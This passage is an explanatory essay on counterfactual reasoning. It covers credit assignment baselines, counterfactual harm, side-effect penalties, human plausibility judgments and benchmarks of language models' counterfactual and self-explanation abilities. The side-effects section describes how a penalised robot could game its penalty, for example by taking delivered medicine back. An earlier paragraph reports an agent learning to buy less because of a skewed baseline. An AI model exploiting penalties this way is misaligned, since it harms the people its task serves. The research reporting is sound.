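In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) instead assume that the randomness in what follows each combination of state and action is independent of the randomness for every other combination. If the imagined run reaches a state and action that also occurred in the real run, they reuse what happened next in the real run. Otherwise, they sample a new outcome.

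The delivery robot's estimate for the tunnel then depends on what counts as part of the state. Suppose the robot tosses a coin to pick its route, takes the bridge, and needs 55 minutes. If the state at the moment of choice includes the rush hour, the estimate for the tunnel is 40 minutes. If the traffic counts as luck that comes after the choice, the bridge trip carries no information about the tunnel, and the estimate is 28 minutes.

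Li, Lee and Bareinboim reply that any standard environment has a representation with independent luck and the same best policy. That is enough for learning which route to take tomorrow. Surio and colleagues similarly prove that their credits are right on average no matter how well the twins share their luck. But the choice of construction matters when someone wants to evaluate one particular run.

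### Compared with what?

Credit is always a difference, so it depends on what we compare the action with. For the average direction of training, this matters less than one might expect. In the usual methods, an action with credit $c$ moves the agent's parameters by $c$ times the gradient of $\ln \pi(a)$, where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of the action. Subtracting a fixed baseline $b$ from every action's credit changes the average movement by

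$$-b \sum_a \pi(a)\, \nabla \ln \pi(a) = -b\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a) = -b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

An agent can compare its action with nothing, a default or its own average behaviour and learn the same thing in the long run. A good baseline for the comparison only makes the learning less noisy. *DeltaTrace* (2026) explains that if the comparison action is drawn at random from the agent's own policy, the average difference in outcome equals the advantage.

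The argument fails if the baseline depends on the action. Suppose a good action succeeds 80% of the time, a mediocre one 50% and a terrible one 10%. If the agent compares the good action with itself and the mediocre one with the terrible one, the good action earns 0 and the mediocre one earns 0.4, so training favours the mediocre action. Meng and colleagues avoid this by choosing the alternative based only on the history, not on the action the agent took.

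Baselines can also mislead when the credit is an estimate. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) reports on a shopping agent whose steps get scores from a separate model. An untrained agent buys the wrong products, so its purchases score lower than its searches. With one baseline for all steps, the agent learned to browse more and buy less. The paper also reports a test that compares each step only with steps of the same kind, such as purchases with other purchases.

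The explanation of an agent's success depends largely on the baseline its actions are compared with. Li, Lee and Bareinboim analysed a 13-step run in which an agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. When the baseline was an agent that acts randomly, nearly every step deserved similar credit, because a random agent would probably have failed at any of them. When it was an agent that walks straight towards the goal but ignores keys and walls, the steps after the door deserved almost no credit, because that agent would have taken them too.

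### When the comparison decides who was harmed

In an example from Richens, Beard and Thompson's 2022 paper on counterfactual harm, half of the patients with a disease recover without treatment. Treatment A cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment B cures 80% and kills 20%. Since 80% of patients recover with either treatment, an agent that learns only from recoveries has no reason to prefer one over the other.

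The treatments look different if we compare each patient's result with what would have happened to that patient without treatment. The table assumes that a treatment's effect on a patient is independent of whether that patient would have recovered without it.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover | 80% | 80% |
| Saved by the treatment | 30% | 40% |
| Killed, but would have recovered untreated | 0% | 10% |

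Here shared luck reduces noise and also changes the estimate of harm. Suppose we simulate a treated patient and an untreated one with *separate* luck. Under either treatment, the treated patient dies and the untreated one recovers in 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of cases. The average benefit is still right, at 30 percentage points for both treatments, but A looks as harmful as B even though A never hurts anyone.

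An agent could subtract a penalty for harm. If the penalty is $\lambda$ per patient harmed, A is worth 0.8 and B is worth $0.8 - 0.1\lambda$, so the agent would prefer A for any penalty above zero. However, the 10% figure depends on the independence assumption. The patients whom B kills might all have died anyway, or all have recovered without it, so the recovery rates and the description of B are consistent with any harm rate from 0% to 20%. Even a rate of 20% wouldn't change the choice here, but the rate could affect the choice if B cured more people than A.

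The agent also has to choose a default to compare each treatment with. A doctor who withholds treatment A harms nobody if the default is no treatment, but if the default is A, the doctor harms the 30% of patients whom A would have saved. An agent's own average behaviour works well as a baseline for training, but it is a particularly bad standard for harm. An agent that gives everyone B would compare each death with what would have happened under its usual treatment, which is also B, and conclude that it had harmed no one.

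### Penalties for side effects

The same difficulty arises when designers try to stop an agent from causing damage that its reward doesn't penalize. They can subtract a penalty for how much the agent changes its surroundings, but they have to choose a baseline to measure the change against. In a 2018 paper on side effects, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind compared several baselines, each of which can fail in a different way.

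The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. The delivery robot would then receive a penalty for every change since the morning, including changes that people made. If a shopkeeper had put a sign on the pavement, the robot might have a reason to remove it.

Comparing the actual world with one where the robot never set off avoids this, because the shopkeeper would have put out the sign anyway. But this comparison can give the robot a reason to undo its good work. Suppose the robot earns its reward by delivering medicine to someone who would have died without it. The patient's survival now counts as a large difference from the world where the robot never set off, so the robot could reduce its penalty by taking the medicine back.

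A stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Once the robot has delivered the medicine, the patient survives whether or not the robot does anything more, so it gains nothing by interfering. But it also has no reason to prevent harm from its earlier actions. Suppose it opened a gate on its way in and a dog is about to run into the road. The dog will get out if the robot does nothing, so the robot receives no further penalty for letting that happen. The penalty would have to apply when the robot opened the gate, which requires predicting the effects of leaving it open.

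None of these baselines works in every case, and recent work on credit assignment hasn't produced a standard one. Li, Lee and Bareinboim consider random behaviour, a fixed reference policy and the agent's own policy, and use the agent's own policy for training. Zhang proposes that researchers always state which comparison action they used, because different choices measure different things. For side effects, "do nothing" is often an unsafe choice. A robot that stops in the middle of a junction may cause a crash, so its designers have to specify a harmless default for that situation, such as clearing the junction before stopping.

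## How do people and language models judge what is close?

Designers can specify which comparison a robot uses in training. But when the delivery company's dispatcher wonders whether the robot should have taken the tunnel, nobody tells her which facts to keep the same. A language model answering that question usually isn't told either. Psychologists and AI researchers have measured what people and language models do in such cases.

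### Similar, or easy to imagine?

In 1982 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two travellers who both miss their flights. One misses his by thirty minutes, and the other, whose flight left late, misses his by five. People expected the second traveller to feel more regret. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people can more easily imagine him catching his flight, and that an alternative seems more plausible the easier it is to imagine.

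*Counterfactual Plausibility and Comparative Similarity* (Stanley, Stewart and De Brigard, 2017) compared ease of imagining with similarity, using events from people's own lives. Forty-four people each described 34 memories, such as tripping over a backpack in a chemistry lecture. A week later, they spent 12.5 seconds imagining a better or worse version of each event, such as jumping over the backpack. The next day, they imagined the same versions again and rated how plausible they were, how similar they were to the memory and how easy they were to imagine.

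Plausibility had a correlation of just over 0.41 with similarity for both better and worse versions. Its correlation with ease was only 0.22 for the better versions and 0.15 for the worse ones. Similarity was the best of the three predictors tested (the third was whether the person had imagined the alternative before), but it accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in the plausibility ratings.

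We can't tell from those ratings whether similarity makes an event seem plausible or the reverse. De Brigard, Henne and Stanley (2021), in *Perceived similarity of imagined possible worlds affects judgments of counterfactual plausibility*, report seven studies with 6,405 participants in total. Again, people found an imagined event more plausible if the world in which it happened seemed more like the real one. When they attended to the differences between the two worlds, they judged the worlds less similar and tended to find the event less plausible. When they attended to what the worlds had in common, they rated both similarity and plausibility higher.

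Stanley and colleagues took the idea from David Lewis, who used similarity to determine what *would* have followed if someone had jumped over the backpack. Their participants instead judged how plausible it was that the jump could have happened at all. An event can be implausible even when it is clear what would have followed from it. For example, the robot may have been very unlikely to take the tunnel this morning, even if it is clear that the tunnel would have taken 40 minutes.

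Later work has further weakened the idea that people find an alternative plausible because it is easy to imagine. In *Plausibility in episodic counterfactual thinking does not depend on the difficulty of the mental simulation*, Morales-Torres, Miceli and De Brigard (2026) first tested 91 people and found that an alternative's plausibility was related to both its vividness and the difficulty of imagining it, but didn't depend solely on either. In two more experiments, with 468 and 77 people, the first alternatives that people imagined were the most plausible and the most vivid, but difficulty didn't follow the same pattern.

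In the team's 2025 conference paper, *Plausibility sampling rather than difficulty influences sequential selection of episodic counterfactual thoughts*, 332 people each imagined four alternatives to one memory. On a five-point scale, the fourth was 0.38 points less plausible than the first. It was also 0.13 points harder to imagine, but that difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Difficulty may still have a small effect, but it doesn't look like the main influence.

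### Small changes to the causes

Suppose John's drive to work usually takes 20 to 30 minutes, and today it took 40. If it had taken less than 40 minutes, how long would it have taken? Quillien, Szollosi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal inference shapes counterfactual plausibility* that 33 minutes seems a much better answer than 2. It lies between a typical time, such as 25 minutes, and one very near the actual time, such as 39.

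People might give answers closer to 40 simply because they prefer nearby numbers. Or they might infer that traffic was heavy today, imagine a drive in traffic that is still fairly heavy, and so give a longer time. The two explanations usually predict the same answers, so Quillien and colleagues invented an animal for which the predictions differ.

The animal eats between 1 and 10 berries a day. On half the days, it has an enzyme in its blood that makes it eat either very few berries or very many. On the other days, it eats a moderate number. Participants looked at records for 40 days and then answered questions such as "On a day when the animal ate one berry, how many would it have eaten if it had eaten more than one?"

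Participants favoured very high numbers of berries as well as low ones. An animal that ate a single berry probably had the enzyme, and an animal with the enzyme might easily have eaten nine or ten. If people only preferred nearby numbers, two berries would have seemed most plausible and ten least. A second group saw the same records but learned that eating affects the enzyme instead, and a third group saw records in which the two were unrelated. The pattern was weak or absent in both groups. The second group had seen the same correlation between berries and enzyme as the first, so people weren't just using that correlation.

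Quillien and colleagues then fitted a model in which a person imagines many alternative days. On each day, the enzyme keeps its inferred state with probability 0.64; otherwise, the model redraws its state at the usual odds. If the animal certainly had the enzyme today, it also has the enzyme on 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 82% of the imagined days. The model draws the other influences on appetite almost entirely afresh, then discards any day that contradicts the antecedent.

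The model's predictions fit people's average judgements very well, with a correlation of 0.96, although the researchers had chosen the model's two adjustable numbers to match those same judgements. They had also excluded 87 of the 294 recruits, mostly for not learning the animal's habits well enough. The result therefore describes people who have understood the causes, and it describes their average judgements better than their individual ones.

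People seem to judge how close an alternative is to what happened more by its causes than by its results. This agrees with Lewis, who gave approximate resemblance little or no weight. But people keep causes fixed less strictly than Lewis's or Pearl's account would, because they sometimes imagine a cause turning out differently even when they have correctly inferred what it was. They consider both how close an alternative is to what happened and how likely it usually is, whereas Hájek would consider only the likelihood.

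### What people think of first

People consider only a few of the endless alternatives to any event, and *Counterfactual Thinking* (De Brigard, 2025) reviews which ones. After an accident on an unusual route home, people tend to think "if only I had taken my usual route". They are less likely to imagine taking a different route after an accident on their usual one. People also tend to imagine changing things that somebody could control, and the last event in a sequence rather than an earlier one. However, the preference for controllable things was found in people reading about somebody else's decision. People thinking about their own decision tend to change outside circumstances instead.

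People rarely change the laws of nature when they imagine alternatives, according to the 2015 review *Cognitive neuroscience of human counterfactual reasoning*. Lewis needed a small miracle to get the robot into the tunnel, but most people would imagine that it had picked the other route, without asking whether the laws and the past allowed that.

Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) reviewed research from across the cognitive sciences in *How we know what not to think* and concluded that the actions people consider by default are both likely and generally valuable. Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021) describe how this could work, based on nine experiments with 3,972 people. In their account, a person stores a rough value for each action, based on how well it has gone in the past. Actions with high values come to mind quickly, and the person then works out what each of those few would lead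 to in the present situation.

*What Comes to Mind?* reports the same mixture when people aren't making a choice. When they think of a number of hours of television someone could watch in a day, the first number reflects both what they think is usual and what they think is good. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) reports something similar in language models from early 2024 or before. Their answers shifted from what is statistically likely towards an ideal, though not always people's ideal.

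Value may not fully explain what comes to mind. Nautilus reports seven experiments in which Tracey Mills and Jonathan Phillips asked more than 2,000 people to think of examples from categories such as zoo animals, vegetables and holidays. Whether something came to mind depended on its position in a space of features, not on how valuable or familiar it was. But it matters little which zoo animal someone thinks of, so value may still guide people when they have a decision to make.

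People also use similarity to decide whether an event is possible. Goulding and Friedman, in *Possibility Judgments May Depend on Assessments of Similarity to Known Events*, had people read about 80 ordinary, unusual and impossible events. The events' average ratings for possibility closely followed their ratings for similarity to events that people knew had happened. People compare the imagined event with everything they know about, rather than with what happened today. This shortcut is sensible, but it could make an unprecedented accident seem impossible.

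### Working out what was hidden

A language model can list far more alternatives than a person has time to consider. Models have had more trouble inferring the background conditions from what actually happened, which is the first of Pearl's three steps.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested this step with short computer programs. One program takes an input *x* and picks a hidden whole number *r* from 2 to 8. If *x* is 15 or less, it returns *r* − *x*. If *x* is more than 15, it returns *x* + *r* when *r* is below 5 and *r* × *x* otherwise.

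Suppose the program received 10 and returned −4. What would it have returned if it had received 20? The first output shows that *r* was 6, so the answer is 6 × 20 = 120. Someone who skipped this inference and ran the program again with an input of 20 could get any of seven results, from 22 to 160.

For comparison, Vashishtha and colleagues gave models the same questions with the hidden number revealed, so the models needed only the last two steps, setting the input and computing the result. The reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were almost perfect on these questions. The table shows how often four models gave exactly the right set of answers when the number was hidden.

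| Model | Short branching programs | Longer branching programs | Programs with "while" loops | Programs with three hidden numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76% | 90% | 74% | 42% |
| QwQ-32B | 55% | 73% | 59% | 41% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 61% | 59% | 47% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 33% | 4% | 42% |

The paper reports that the reasoning models scored below half on counterfactual questions, but its figures show that this is true only of the programs with three hidden numbers. On the other programs, their scores fell much less. The general result still holds, since hiding numbers made the questions harder for every model.

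It also made word problems harder. In one, Ravi orders catering trays at $68 each with a 14% discount, plus an unstated service fee per tray. Six trays cost $353.88 with the fee, and the question is what eleven would cost. Without the fee, six trays would cost $350.88, so the fee is 50 cents a tray, and eleven trays would cost $643.28 + $5.50 = $648.78. GPT-4o got 69% of such problems right, compared with 93% when the problem stated the fee.

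Vashishtha and colleagues describe three ways the models' reasoning went wrong. Some models tried every possible value of the hidden number, some split the problem into needless cases, and some assumed a value, such as *r* = 3, because the problem looked too complex. Trying every value is slow but correct if there are only a few. Assuming a value is worse because it ignores the evidence.

Larger models in the Qwen family calculated more accurately but were no better at planning the inference. Reinforcement learning on short branching programs helped more. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 14% to 68% on programs of that kind, and from 18% to 36% on programs with three hidden numbers, which the model had never trained on. The model still scored only 8% on programs with loops.

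The survey *World Models* (2026) notes that even a correct inference can leave several hidden states possible. Vashishtha and colleagues allowed for this by asking for every output consistent with the evidence. However, their sample questions don't give the range of the hidden numbers, and a wider range can allow more answers. Some of the failures may therefore be due to this missing information.

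That test used models from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated it with models from 2026. Newer tests measure other things. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked small open models a question, then a changed version of it, then a version with the change undone, so the last answer should match the first. On school mathematics, most models were more often accurate than consistent, while on short Python programs the reverse was generally true. But consistency is weak evidence of good reasoning, because a model can achieve it by ignoring the change. In this test, it could also copy its first answer.

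*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, August 2026) has the most recent result for leading models. It asked six models 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. GPT-5.5 scored highest with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. The answers often skipped causal steps or went back to describing the world as it is.

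Half of each score is the share of causal links in the answer that the text itself supports, and the other half measures how well the answer covers a list of points prepared for that question. GPT-5.4 did the grading, so the winner and the grader came from the same company. The scores show that the models' explanations had gaps. Nobody knows the correct answers, so the test can't measure how often the models' conclusions were wrong.

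### What would have changed the answer?

Suppose a language model predicts that a 60-year-old man has a high risk of heart disease, and his doctor asks what would have to be different for it to predict a low risk. The model's answer is that it would have predicted a low risk if his blood pressure had been 110 instead of 135. This is a counterfactual about the model itself, and the doctor can check it by describing the same patient with a blood pressure of 110 in a new conversation.

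Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, carried out this check on seven models, including o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models predicted people's incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four features. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible combinations of feature values, so the researchers could collect a model's prediction for every one and find the smallest change that actually altered its answer.

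A proposed change is valid if it alters the prediction and minimal if no smaller change would do so. When asked only for a change, the models nearly always gave valid ones, but these were far too large. All of o3's changes were valid, but on average they exceeded the smallest valid change by 16%, 42% and 50% of the largest possible distance in the three tasks. When o3 had to change a house to make it worth more than $1.5 million, it proposed the biggest house in the data, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46% of cases.

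When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. Only about 40% of o3's proposals were now valid, although the valid ones overshot by only 1% or 2%. In the income task, the average share of valid changes across the seven models fell from 97% to 36%. The models found the smallest possible change 15% of the time, compared with 3% without the instruction.

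Mayne and colleagues checked whether the models' predictions were too erratic to explain. They retested the failed proposals from one model, Llama 3.3 70B, using 50 wordings of the prediction task, and 91% failed under every wording. The model's predictions were consistent enough to explain, but it couldn't tell where they would change. This is the opposite of the five-and-ten problem, where an agent goes wrong because it can prove too much about its own choice.

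In a September 2026 follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues had ten open models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that their own classification of the text would change. Each doubling of model size went with a 12-percentage-point increase in the share of edits that worked. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success.

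The two results are compatible. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text survived an edit, which doesn't show whether a smaller edit would also have worked. Nobody can list every possible film review, so they had no way to find the smallest edit that would have worked. Their models come from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families of 2024, so the study shows more about the effect of model size than about the newest systems.

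They also found that an explanation can seem more reasonable to a reader while becoming less accurate. When a model first had to name the evidence behind its classification, its edits stayed closer to the original and better matched the evidence that human annotators had marked. But fewer of the edits changed the classification, so as explanations they described the model less well.

### Should the agent or the theory give way?

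When people or models judge closeness differently from the formal accounts, they may be using another standard of similarity, considering too few alternatives, or making a mistake. Each of these causes a different problem in the delivery case.

Suppose the dispatcher treats traffic the way Quillien and colleagues' participants treated the enzyme. She knows that the robot met rush-hour traffic on the bridge this morning, and that 40% of all days have a rush hour. She keeps the rush hour with probability 0.64 and otherwise draws the traffic afresh:

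$$P(\text{rush hour}) = 0.64 + 0.36 \times 0.4 = 0.784$$

$$\text{tunnel time} = 0.784 \times 40 + 0.216 \times 20 \approx 36 \text{ minutes}$$

The 0.64 comes from an experiment about berries, so this is only an illustration. Her answer mixes this morning's 40 minutes with the 28 minutes for an average day, which makes her estimate of the time the robot lost by taking the bridge about four minutes too high. She should use the causal model's answer instead, because she knows that the route doesn't affect the traffic.

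In John's drive, though, "less than 40 minutes", like "tunnel or ferry", gives Pearl's method no definite value to set. Quillien and colleagues' model does give an answer, because it assigns a probability to each way of making the antecedent true. For a vague antecedent like this one, people's judgments should take precedence over the theory, or the theory should at least adopt the way people make them. The backtracking procedure of von Kügelgen and colleagues can already accommodate this.

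There is no good reason for the theory to match people's judgement when that judgement depends on what they attend to. If the dispatcher lists every way a tunnel trip differs from a bridge trip, the tunnel may seem more far-fetched, but its travel time hasn't changed. If she stops considering the tunnel for that reason, the robot loses 15 minutes every time it meets rush hour on the bridge.

The formal accounts compare actions on a list, so someone must first decide which actions to include. Including only a few is often sensible. Suppose the robot could also take a ferry. The trip normally takes an hour, but on one morning in ten a boat is about to leave and it takes only 25 minutes. With a traffic report, the robot takes the bridge on quiet days and the tunnel in rush hour. In rush hour, checking the ferry timetable would let it find a route 15 minutes faster than the tunnel one time in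 ten, saving 1.5 minutes on average. If the check takes longer than that, the robot should ignore the ferry, even though the ferry would sometimes have been the best choice.

The habit of questioning only unusual choices is harder to defend. If the robot took the bridge every day, a slow trip would seem like bad luck with traffic, and people might not think of the tunnel. The robot would then miss the six minutes per trip that a traffic report could save. A company can avoid this by reviewing a random sample of trips, including ordinary ones.

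A preference for good options also causes errors when it affects a planner's estimates of outcomes as well as which actions it considers. It makes sense for a planner to think first of routes that have worked well. But suppose it estimates a travel time as halfway between the average and the ideal, as the first number that comes to mind might be. If the bridge and the tunnel both average 28 minutes, and their best possible times are 10 and 20 minutes, the planner would expect 19 minutes on the bridge and 24 in the tunnel. It would prefer the bridge by five minutes although the two are equally fast on average. This kind of optimism favours whichever option varies more, so the planner should not rely on it when comparing routes.

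A language model's judgment of what is close should also be set aside when it contains a plain error. A model that assumed quiet roads this morning would estimate 20 minutes for the tunnel and conclude that the robot had lost 35 minutes instead of 15. One that ignored the 55-minute trip and used the average for all days would answer 28. Both ignore evidence of how heavy the traffic was, so neither answer reflects a different but reasonable idea of closeness.

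The model's explanations of its own choices can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the robot's planner is a language model that sends the robot through the tunnel when the forecast chance of rain is 40% or less, and over the bridge otherwise. Today the forecast was 70%, and the dispatcher asks what forecast would have sent the robot through the tunnel. If the planner's answer is "0%", it is true, but she learns little about other days from it. If the answer is "65%", it is false, and the next time the forecast is 65% she will expect the robot to be in the tunnel when it is on the bridge.

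An answer of 35% would go slightly further than necessary, but it might be more useful than 40%, because Mayne and colleagues found that predictions are least stable right at the boundary. The change can therefore be slightly larger than the minimum, but it still has to work. The dispatcher can check that it does by restoring the planner's state from this morning and running it with the forecast the planner proposed.
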